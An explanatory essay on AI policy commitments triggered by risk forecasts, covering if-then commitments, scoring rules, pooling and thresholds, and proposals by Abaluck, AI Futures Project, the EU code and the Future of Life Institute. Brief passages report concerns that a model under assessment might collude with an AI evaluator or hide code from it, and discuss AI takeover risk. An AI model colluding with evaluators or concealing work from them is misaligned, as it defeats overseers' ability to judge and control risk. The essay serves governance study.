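# AI governance commitments triggered by forecasts, and how to protect them from interested forecasters

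## What a forecast-triggered commitment consists of

A forecast-triggered commitment is a promise or rule, fixed in advance, to take a specific action when a forecast crosses a set level. In AI governance, the action might be pausing the training of new models, adopting a set of safeguards, or releasing money for safety work. The forecast is usually the probability that AI systems will reach some dangerous ability, or cause some defined harm, by a certain date. A forecast can come before both the harm and proof of the dangerous ability, which lets a government act earlier. Waiting for the harm is too late, and even waiting for proof may not leave enough time to build the safeguards.

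Forecasters who know the most about AI tend to care what happens to it. Employees of an AI developer know things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a pause would cost their employer money. Campaigners for a slowdown also follow the field closely. When forecasts help decide whether a pause happens, both groups have a reason to misreport what they believe. How much damage this does depends on how the commitment is designed.

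### The if-then commitment

A forecast-triggered commitment is a variation on a simpler kind, the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer names in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would call for. If a model turns out to have that capability, the developer delays deployment or further development until the safeguards are ready.

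Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes roughly define this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

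Part of the attraction was political. People who expected the dangerous capability within a year or two could sign such a commitment, and so could people who thought it would never arrive, because they expected to do little more than some testing. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

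The promise to pause has fared worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, in a revision that Karnofsky himself led. Karnofsky's retrospective, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the original aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which did not require the commitments to be ironclad.

A triggered commitment is any promise of this form, whatever condition follows the "if". Karnofsky's version has an evidence trigger, a condition that is met when someone has observed something, such as a test result, an incident or an amount of computing power. For example, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes safeguards that tighten automatically as measured quantities such as computing power grow.

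An evidence trigger can include a buffer, as Karnofsky recommends, so that the "then" applies when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Anthropic's first policy had one. The company tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and set its tests to trigger about sixfold below the level it was worried about. Because the buffer was larger than the gap between tests, a model should not be able to go from passing safely to being dangerous between two tests. But choosing the size of the buffer already requires a small forecast.

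### What changes when the "if" is a forecast

A forecast trigger is a condition that is met when a forecast probability or date crosses a set threshold. Forecast wording is almost as old as the if-then commitment. OpenAI's December 2023 framework required hardened security if the company's models reached, or were "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk.

A recent case shows how far the two kinds of trigger can come apart. Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 10, 2026, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports, the company told American securities regulators that it had met this threshold, on the strength of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". One day earlier it had published its assessment of its newest model, which in its view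 had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. There is no contradiction here. If the trigger is what one model can do, it has not fired. If the trigger is what the company expects, it has. (This was one company's judgement about itself, and no outside panel had a part in it.)

The forecast provides lead time, the time between when a trigger fires and the event it is meant to prevent. Security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service takes years to build, so a warning that arrives along with the dangerous model is not much use.

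Forecast triggers give sceptics less reason to sign. A sceptic could sign Karnofsky's commitment expecting never to have to act on it, because it takes effect only if the capability arrives. A forecast trigger can take effect because other people believe the capability is coming, so the sceptic may have to bear the burden of guarding against a danger they think is imaginary. The disagreement that the if-then form was supposed to set aside then becomes a disagreement about whether the trigger has been met.

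It is also much harder to tell whether the trigger should have fired. If a panel puts the chance of an incident at 10% and none follows, the panel may still have been correct, since nothing should follow nine times out of ten. An evaluator can check a test result by repeating the test on the same model, but can't rerun the year to check a forecast. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events a forecaster rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and serious AI incidents are too rare to supply one.

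Evidence triggers also depend on judgement, because someone has to interpret the test results. Anthropic (2026) explained its February revision partly by saying that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were out by the time they finished. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, had anticipated some of this. He suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, and treating a model that does well on it as probably dangerous, because no practical way of checking further would remain.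 A forecast, however, rests entirely on judgement, and a forecaster can change it by writing down another number.

### The six parts

A working forecast trigger needs a question, a set of forecasters, a pooling rule, a threshold, an action and a release condition.

The forecast question has to be precise enough that people who otherwise disagree would agree on the answer afterwards. "Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that each question specify the condition it assumes, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the role AI must have played. The last of these is likely to cause the most argument. For example, if a man poisons a reservoir after asking a chatbot a few questions about chemistry, people may disagree about whether AI caused the poisoning.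 Someone must have the job of ruling on such cases, under rules written before the cases arise.

The designer must also decide who the forecasters are, who picks them, what information they see and what they earn. An interested forecaster is one who stands to gain or lose from the triggered action, apart from any reward for accuracy. The term describes a person's position, not their honesty, so a developer's employee is an interested forecaster even if every forecast they have given was sincere.

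When there are several forecasters, the commitment needs a rule for combining their answers into a single number, the pooled forecast. The usual choices are the mean and the median (the middle answer), and which one is used can decide whether the action is triggered. Suppose three people honestly answer 2%, 3% and 40%. The mean is 15% and the median is 3%, so a threshold of 10% triggers the action only if the rule uses the mean.

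The threshold is the level at which the trigger fires, and there is a simple way to think about where it belongs. Karnofsky's test for a good tripwire is that, in principle, the mitigations should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits of AI that they delay. Write *H* for the harm the incident would do, *C* for the cost of the action, and *e* for the share of the risk that the action removes. Acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* satisfies

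*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*).

If the incident would do $100 billion of damage and a pause costing $10 billion would certainly prevent it, the threshold should be 10%. If the pause would only halve the risk, the threshold should be 20%. Nobody knows these quantities well. For harms on the scale of human extinction, the formula gives thresholds so low that almost any forecast would cross them, which is one reason people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about when to act.

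A commitment also includes the action that the forecast triggers. "Pause AI development" leaves open which companies must stop, whether they may finish a training run already under way, whether they may keep selling existing models, and who checks compliance. These details also affect forecasters' incentives, because the more the action would cost a company, the more its employees stand to lose by honestly giving a high forecast.

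The release condition is what must hold before the triggered action ends. It might be a date, a completed safety audit, or another forecast of the chance of an incident if development resumes. Without one, a temporary measure becomes permanent, or whoever has the most influence at the time decides when it ends. If the action starts and ends at the same threshold, say 10%, a pooled forecast that moves between 9.9% and 10.1% would stop and restart an industry every few weeks. To prevent this, a designer might require the forecast to stay below the threshold for a fixed period before the action ends.

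### Scoring a forecast

Designers who want honest forecasts usually start by paying forecasters for accuracy. The most common measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, double the one in common use now.

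Brier was worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, predicting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His score removes the temptation, and a small calculation shows how. Take a forecaster who believes that an incident has a 12% chance. If she says 12%, she scores 0.7744 when the incident happens and 0.0144 when it doesn't. Weighting these by her own beliefs gives

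0.12 × 0.7744 + 0.88 × 0.0144 = 0.1056.

If she says 5% instead, the same sum comes to 0.1105, and if she says 20% it comes to 0.1120, both of which are worse. In general, someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

Some reasonable-looking formulas don't reward honest forecasts. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of about 0.21 for saying 12% and only 0.12 for saying 0%. She would do best by saying 0%, even though she believes the chance of an incident is 12%.

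A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster with no other stake does best, on average, by reporting their real probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this formally. Let S(*P*, *Q*) be the reward a forecaster expects from reporting *P* while believing *Q*. The rule is proper if S(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ S(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* and *Q* are the same. The Brier score, paid out so that a lower score earns more, is strictly proper. The definition covers only the reward from the score, so the guarantee does not extend to an interested forecaster, who also cares whether the action is triggered.

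### A panel of ten

Consider an invented panel. Ten forecasters each give the chance that a defined serious AI incident will happen within 12 months if development continues. The pooled forecast is the mean of their answers, and if it is 10% or more, a pause follows. Six of the ten are independent, two work for an AI developer, and two campaign for a pause. This is what they really believe:

| Forecasters | Honest probabilities | Sum |
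|---|---|---|
| Six independents | 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 13%, 15% | 63 |
| Two developer employees | 7%, 8% | 15 |
| Two pause advocates | 14%, 19% | 33 |

The sums add up to 111, so the honest mean is 11.1%, and the pause is triggered.

Someone who saw only the panel's ten beliefs could not pick out the four people with a stake. Both employees are below the panel's average, but one independent is lower than either. One advocate is above everyone else, and the other is between two of the independents. This pattern is realistic, since people often join a company or a campaign because of what they already think about the risk.

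### Where interest can enter

People with a stake in the outcome can influence a forecast-triggered commitment in three ways. Most plainly, a forecaster can believe one number and state another. A developer can also influence the forecasts by choosing what to show the panel about its newest models, so that even entirely sincere independent forecasters may be wrong. Finally, those who must act on the forecasts can decline to do so, because a person or a board usually has to declare that the threshold has been met and then order the pause. Experience with if-then commitments is already discouraging on this last point. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy was that crossing a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

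## Proposals to use forecasts as triggers for AI policy

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would use forecasts to restrict AI developers directly. One would pause development when the forecast risk of a disaster gets too high. The other would cap the existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future) that each company may create in a month. A European code of practice already calls for developers to make forecasts, though with much weaker consequences, and a public statement from 2025 proposes banning superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. None of the four specifies all six parts of a working trigger, and they most often leave the pooling rule and the threshold unspecified.

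### Pausing on a forecast of disaster

Abaluck, an economist at Yale, thinks that if-then commitments can take effect too late. A model's measured abilities may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and it may already have become dangerous in a way nobody tested for. He proposes instead that a government agency or its contractor build a set of forecasting models on top of the most capable AI models available. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming development continues as planned.

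In his sample question, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, access to GPT-7 contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world.

Under Abaluck's proposal, if the forecast risk is too high, frontier development pauses and human auditors examine its safety. The pause ends when the forecast risk *given resumption* has fallen for a fixed period. Forecasting the risk given resumption prevents the pause from triggering its own end. A pause should make a disaster less likely, so a forecast of the risk as things stand would drop soon after the pause began. But Abaluck doesn't say how far the forecast must fall or how long the fixed period is. Read literally, his condition would let development resume after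 a fall from 30% to 25%.

He also doesn't set a general threshold, though he writes that regulators would have to act immediately if the risk of an extinction event within the next year exceeded 10%. That figure is best read as a level at which action is overdue, since he also thinks even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown. He gives no figure for the million-death disaster in his sample question.

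The four horizons would need different thresholds, too. A steady risk of 10% a year is about 0.9% a month. If a regulator applied the 10% threshold to the one-month forecast, it would tolerate a risk of about 72% over the year.

The forecasts have to be combined both across disasters and across evaluators. Abaluck wants a rule, fixed in advance, for turning the probabilities of different disasters into one headline number, and suggests that it might take the largest. Suppose the evaluators give each of five independent disasters a 4% chance. The largest probability is 4%, but the chance that at least one disaster happens is about 18%, so only the second measure would cross a 10% threshold. The evaluators will also disagree about the same disaster, and Abaluck offers no rule for combining their estimates.

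Software evaluators can update their forecasts every day and cover obscure events that would never attract enough traders for a prediction market (a market where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens). They also have no salaries or shares to protect. But the obvious suppliers of the underlying models are the companies whose work the evaluators would judge. Abaluck himself worries that a model under assessment might collude with an evaluator, for instance by offering it something in return for a misleading forecast. He would therefore use evaluators from several sources, keep developers from learning which ones, and have any detected communication trigger harsh regulatory action.

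To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. A company that had to stop work because of a probability would presumably want to see the reasoning behind it, but Abaluck doesn't discuss appeals.

Abaluck judged that the best human forecasters still beat the best models, so he would add forecasts from superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy) until the models catch up, which may be soon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude still looked far from the professional level in May 2026, but that comparison left out specialised forecasting systems, which add the equivalent of about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Abaluck would also test the evaluators on events that happen often enough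 to give them a track record, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and minor security incidents. This is sensible, but skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to pandemics. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions can be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. It helps that Abaluck's questions are short and precise, but they still concern events that have never happened.

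Companies could try to hide information from the evaluators. To deter this, Abaluck proposes regular audits, backed by large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and criminal liability for wilful concealment. The AI models might also hide code from the evaluators on their own. He thinks regulators probably can't prevent this entirely, and that evaluators should allow for the possibility in their forecasts.

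Abaluck also points out that his trigger depends on how likely a disaster is if development continues, while a regulator deciding whether to pause also needs to know how much a pause would reduce that risk. If the risk is 12% without a pause and 11% with one, a 10% threshold would stop an industry to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Abaluck prefers the simpler forecast because a policy's effect depends so heavily on its details. His trigger can therefore show that some action is needed, but not that a pause is the right one.

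### A monthly limit on existential risk

In July 2026 or shortly after, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do it. The group is a small nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Three of the options need no forecast of risk. The government could pause improvements to frontier models, require companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, or forbid them to use their newest models for AI research. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, which the group considers the best option if a government could run it competently.

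The forecasters would be outside risk assessors whom companies must admit and give roughly the same access as an employee. They would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a specific future period. The pooled forecast would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The group doesn't say what the weights should be or who should choose them.

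Its example ceiling is about 1% existential risk per company per month. AI Futures Project doesn't show its working, but its figures fit a simple calculation. It supposes that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75%, and thinks regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 18 months makes 54 company-months. If each carries the same risk *r*, and humanity has a 60% chance of getting through all of them, then

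(1 − *r*)^54 = 0.6, so *r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%.

By the same method, the full-speed risk of 75% comes to about 2.5% per company-month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

But the 18 months is the length of the transition at full speed, and the policy is meant to slow it down. Elsewhere in the post, the group estimates that pacing by the United States alone could add at most about a year. Adding 12 months for each of the three companies brings the total to 90 company-months. If every company used its full 1% monthly allowance, the total risk would then be about 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a monthly ceiling of about 0.57%. A fourth company would add its own allowance. So a monthly ceiling limits the total risk only if somebody also limits the number of months and companies, or lowers the ceiling as these grow.

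AI Futures Project presents 1% as an illustration and admits it is enormous. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The group still thinks companies might find 1% extremely hard to achieve because AI would be changing so fast.

The level is based on what the United States could achieve alone, and the group would relax it if China sped up. A developer that wanted more leeway could therefore try to persuade the assessors that its own risk is low, or the government that China is catching up.

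A company whose estimated risk exceeded the ceiling would have to lower it, but could choose how. It might withdraw a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's), switch to a safer but less efficient design, or monitor its systems more closely. This is more flexible than a pause and rewards companies for finding cheap ways to be safe. The restriction would presumably end when the estimate fell below the ceiling. The group doesn't specify a penalty for a company that stays above it.

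The forecast question is also hard to write because a takeover might happen in many small steps. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful, but the group expects less agreement on it and finds it somewhat vague.

AI Futures Project expects companies to press the scheme's assessors to find that the companies' AI isn't risky, and thinks it difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. It also says a badly run version could do harm by displacing simpler rules that are harder to game.

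Its other warning is that officials could use a risk estimate to punish a company they dislike. The estimate is ultimately an assessor's judgement, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. Officials can't easily misuse a limit on computing power in this way, because it applies to every frontier company alike. Using the same weights for every company's risk estimate removes one way to do this, but it doesn't stop an assessor from being harsher on one company than on another. The government is therefore also an interested party in such a scheme, even if it never submits a forecast.

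The group has since put more emphasis on pausing first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, on the group's blog, Lifland (2026) writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### A speed limit that ignores the company's forecast

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a rule that, unlike both of these proposals, doesn't need outsiders to find out what the companies know. In the paper's mathematical model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't reverse what it has done. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. People learn about it partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The company learns at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because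 it either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's scale in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose, based only on its own information, if it ran the technology itself. The company may operate at any scale up to the cap without penalty but may never exceed it.

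A small example shows why the regulator can do well without asking the company anything. Suppose scaling up gives society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 2 if it is harmful. The company gets the same gain but bears only half the loss. Society should want to scale up only when the chance that the technology is beneficial is above two thirds, while the company wants to whenever the chance is above a half. If the company holds back voluntarily, it must put the chance below a half, and society would hold back too if it had the same information. The company therefore acts on its bad news without anyone having to rely on its reports.

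The full model is more complicated, because waiting has value when scaling up is irreversible, but the same reasoning carries over. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best possible worst-case result, whatever the company's way of learning and however strong its taste for risk. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later on. (This second proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.)

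The company can't gain by shading its forecast, because the cap doesn't depend on it. The drawback is that a company with excellent private evidence of safety must wait until the regulator learns the same thing. The regulator also needs its own probabilities to set the cap, and Abaluck cites the model in support of setting such limits with conditional forecasts. That would bring back the forecasters, along with whatever interests they have. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

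### The European duty to forecast

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. A developer that signs must define risk tiers, which are mainly levels of dangerous capability, and include at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

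The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain the assumptions behind it. It may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". An estimate produced this way would be close to a pooled forecast, but a pool of AI developers would contain only interested forecasters. There is little sign that developers have formed such a pool. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of a July 2026 meeting between the code's signatories and EU officials, mentions no joint forecast.

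The developer must forecast when its models will reach each tier and disclose that forecast, but a change in the estimate does not automatically trigger safeguards. The safeguards planned for each tier apply once a model reaches it, which is an evidence trigger. If the developer moves its expected date from 2029 to next spring, it has to keep its safety framework up to date and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

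Under another clause in the code, a developer must take appropriate measures before proceeding if the risks from a model are unacceptable, or are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon" unacceptable. These measures include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and reassessing the risks. The clause works as a forecast trigger, although the code doesn't specify what probability counts as "reasonably foreseeable" or how many months count as "soon". The developer makes the judgement itself, and the clause doesn't mention the estimate of when the next tier will arrive.

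Even so, the estimate may be useful because it leaves a dated record that officials can compare with later events and with the developer's other statements. If a company told the AI Office to expect a dangerous capability in 2030 but told its investors to expect it in 2027, officials could ask it to explain the difference.

### Consensus as a condition for lifting a ban

A forecast can also determine when a restriction ends. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Lifting the prohibition would take "strong public buy-in" as well as a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and be able to control it.

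The ban has no trigger because it would start at once. Lifting it would depend on a forecast, since whether developers *will* build superintelligence safely is a question about the future. The forecasters are scientists, and "broad consensus" has to serve as both the rule for pooling their forecasts and the threshold for lifting the ban. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree, how sure each must be, or which scientists count, including whether those who work for AI developers do. Public buy-in isn't a forecast, but a government would need a way to measure it, such as a poll or a referendum.

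Under a consensus rule, interested forecasters who are already below the threshold cannot affect the result by lowering their forecasts further. Take the invented panel of ten from the previous section, and suppose that a ban ends when eight of the ten put the chance of a serious incident below 10%. Only four honestly put it that low, so the ban continues. The two developer employees are among them, at 7% and 8%, so answering 0% instead would not change the count. Under a rule that used the mean, those same false answers would have lowered the pooled forecast from 11.1% to 9.6%.

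But three people can now keep the ban in place, however strong the evidence that persuades the other seven. The two pause advocates would need only one independent to side with them, so people would fight over who sits on the panel rather than over the numbers. If a third advocate replaced an independent, the ban could never end unless at least one advocate agreed.

The rule also determines what happens when experts are unsure or disagree. Development tends to continue if a forecast has to cross a threshold before a pause begins, whereas a ban stays in place if experts have to agree before it ends. Supporters of the statement would say the stakes justify keeping the ban in such cases, but it could outlast good evidence of safety. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions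 about AI risk. If they are right, more data alone might not produce a broad consensus for a long time.

### Forecasts and money

A forecast might also trigger funding. For example, a government could promise extra money for biosecurity if the pooled forecast of an AI-assisted attack rose above some level. There doesn't seem to be a prominent proposal of this kind for AI, although a less prominent one may exist.

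*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Empiricrafting, 2026) comes closest to proposing a forecast trigger. In it, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropic donors sponsor prediction markets on AI's effects. Traders could bet on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, or on when AI will reach a given benchmark score. The sponsor would pay people to post offers to trade, so that others could enter and leave the market easily, while the traders who set the price would risk their own money. They hope that students, firms and policymakers would use the prices in their decisions, but no price would commit anyone to act.

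Their tests for a good contract are also useful for writing forecast triggers. Anyone should be able to check the outcome, the data source should continue to exist, and the outcome should be too large for a trader to influence. Official employment figures for a major occupation pass all three tests. A contract on whether AI *caused* some change fails the first, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. This is a problem for Abaluck's questions, which have to specify AI's causal role. His sample question would be easy to settle without that clause, but it would then also count a pandemic that AI did not cause.

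A funding trigger might be a better place to start than a pause, because the threshold depends on the cost of acting and a grant costs far less than stopping an industry. Suppose that $50 million of biosecurity work would halve the risk of an incident that does $100 billion of damage. By the formula in the previous section, the money is worth spending once the probability passes 0.1%. If the forecast turns out to have been too high, the donor has lost $50 million but may have funded some useful vaccine research. However, the interested forecasters would now be biosecurity researchers, who know a lot about the risk but whose forecasts would affect whether they get a grant.

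### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues instead argue that policymakers should treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Governments could prepare for several plausible AI futures, including ones in which AGI arrives very soon, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

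Part of their case is that forecasts are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The newer survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though the two questions sound rather similar. Changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A commitment to act when the median date comes within 15 years might therefore be triggered or not depending on who drafted the question.

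They also point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet. Forecasts that AGI is close can likewise attract money and talent, which may bring it closer.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that if a government wants triggers, it should choose observable ones. Their examples are AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Crossing either threshold would prompt a reassessment of plans, a much milder action than a pause.

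These objections apply most strongly to triggers based on the date of AGI. Abaluck's questions cover a year at most, name a specific outcome, and come with a plan for testing the forecasters on more frequent events. Both he and the RAND reviewers want forecasts that compare the results of different choices. The reviewers' reason is that a forecast giving an event a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a given policy would change that chance.

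Scenario planning doesn't remove the need to decide when to act, either, even if it gives a government a well-rehearsed plan for pausing AI development. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, there may be little time to gather evidence first, and the most important decisions may have to be made before that evidence is available. They recommend preparing now, which makes sense for plans and institutions that cost little to have ready. Preparation helps less with actions like a pause, which are expensive to carry out even when the plan is ready.

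### The proposals compared

| Part | Abaluck | AI Futures Project | European Commission | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance of a defined disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months if development continues | Existential risk from one company's operations over a set period | When the developer will pass its next risk tier; whether risk will soon be unacceptable | Whether developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably |
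| Forecasters | AI evaluators, with human superforecasters until the models match them | Outside assessors with employee-level access | The developer, which may draw on joint forecasts with other developers | Scientists; which ones is open |
| Pooling rule | Perhaps the largest of several risks; open for disagreements between evaluators | Weighted average; weights open | None | "Broad" consensus, undefined |
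| Threshold | Open; 10% extinction risk within a year as an example | About 1% per company per month, as an example | No number | Open |
| Action | Pause in frontier development | Company must lower its risk; penalty open | None from the date estimate; restrictions and safeguards if unacceptable risk is foreseeable soon | Ban that starts at once |
| Release condition | Fall in the forecast risk of resuming; size and duration open | Risk back below the ceiling (implied) | New assessment that finds the risk acceptable | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |

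## Who has an interest in the forecast

The members of the invented panel of ten were already labelled, but the designer of a real panel has to work out each member's interests. One of the "independents" might own shares in a chipmaker, and one of the employees might work for a company that would benefit from the pause.

### A test of interest

Whether someone has an interest in the forecast depends on how much they could gain or lose, which outcome would benefit them, and whether their gain or loss depends on whether the trigger fires or only on whether their forecast is right.

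A forecaster's stake is the difference between how well off she would be if the trigger fired and if it didn't. Suppose an employee holds $2 million of shares in her company, and a pause would cut the share price by 20%. Her stake is $400,000, not counting the chance that she loses her job. By this measure almost everyone has some stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so someone with $100,000 in an index fund would lose about $8,000 if a pause cut the price of those shares by 20%. A panel that barred everyone with a pension would have few members, so only stakes above a minimum size should count.

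Whether someone gains or loses from a forecast depends on the action it triggers as well as on who they are. An AI company's employee loses if the government pauses every company, but may gain if it pauses only her employer's main competitor.

A professional forecaster whose clients pay for accuracy benefits from being right, whether or not a pause follows. Designers want forecasters to have this kind of stake. The value of an employee's shares, by contrast, depends on whether the trigger fires. A few stakes depend on the published number itself. For example, a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money after a forecast of 8% than after one of 2%, even if both are below the 10% threshold.

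Money is the easiest stake to measure. Forecasters may also have careers at stake. An employee who helps to stop her company's work may not be welcome there afterwards, and a campaigner who gives a low estimate may lose allies. Forecasters have an ideological stake if they favor or oppose the action regardless of the forecast. Past public statements can also bias a forecaster, because someone who has told journalists for years that the risk is tiny would find it embarrassing to put it at 15%.

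| Party | Main stake | Usual direction | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, company value | Against a pause, unless rivals would lose more | Trigger |
| Employee with shares | Shares, job, standing with colleagues | As for the employer, though personal views vary | Trigger |
| Investor | Value of holdings | Against an industry-wide pause; mixed if it covers one company | Trigger |
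| Rival lab | Customers, time to catch up | For a pause that stops only the leader | Trigger |
| Pause advocate | Policy goal, reputation | For | Trigger |
| Safety organisation | Grants, influence | Towards higher stated risk | Mostly the published number |
| Evaluator | Pay, access, future jobs | Often towards the companies; sometimes towards more risk, which means more work | Trigger and published number |
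| Forecaster with a public record | Reputation | Towards earlier forecasts | Being right, or looking consistent |
| Trader in AI event contracts | Payout | Either | Being right, unless the trigger affects the contract |

Evaluators may have reasons to understate danger or to overstate it, so they can't be assumed to all lean the same way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for a job at the company. If the company matched that pay, the money would come from funders who are deeply invested in its success. Evaluators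 also need the company's permission to do their work, unless a law guarantees them access. But an evaluator who finds serious danger may attract more funding and more demand for evaluations.

### Why developers don't all oppose restrictions

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day and, by Willison's account, 1,324 a few days later, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

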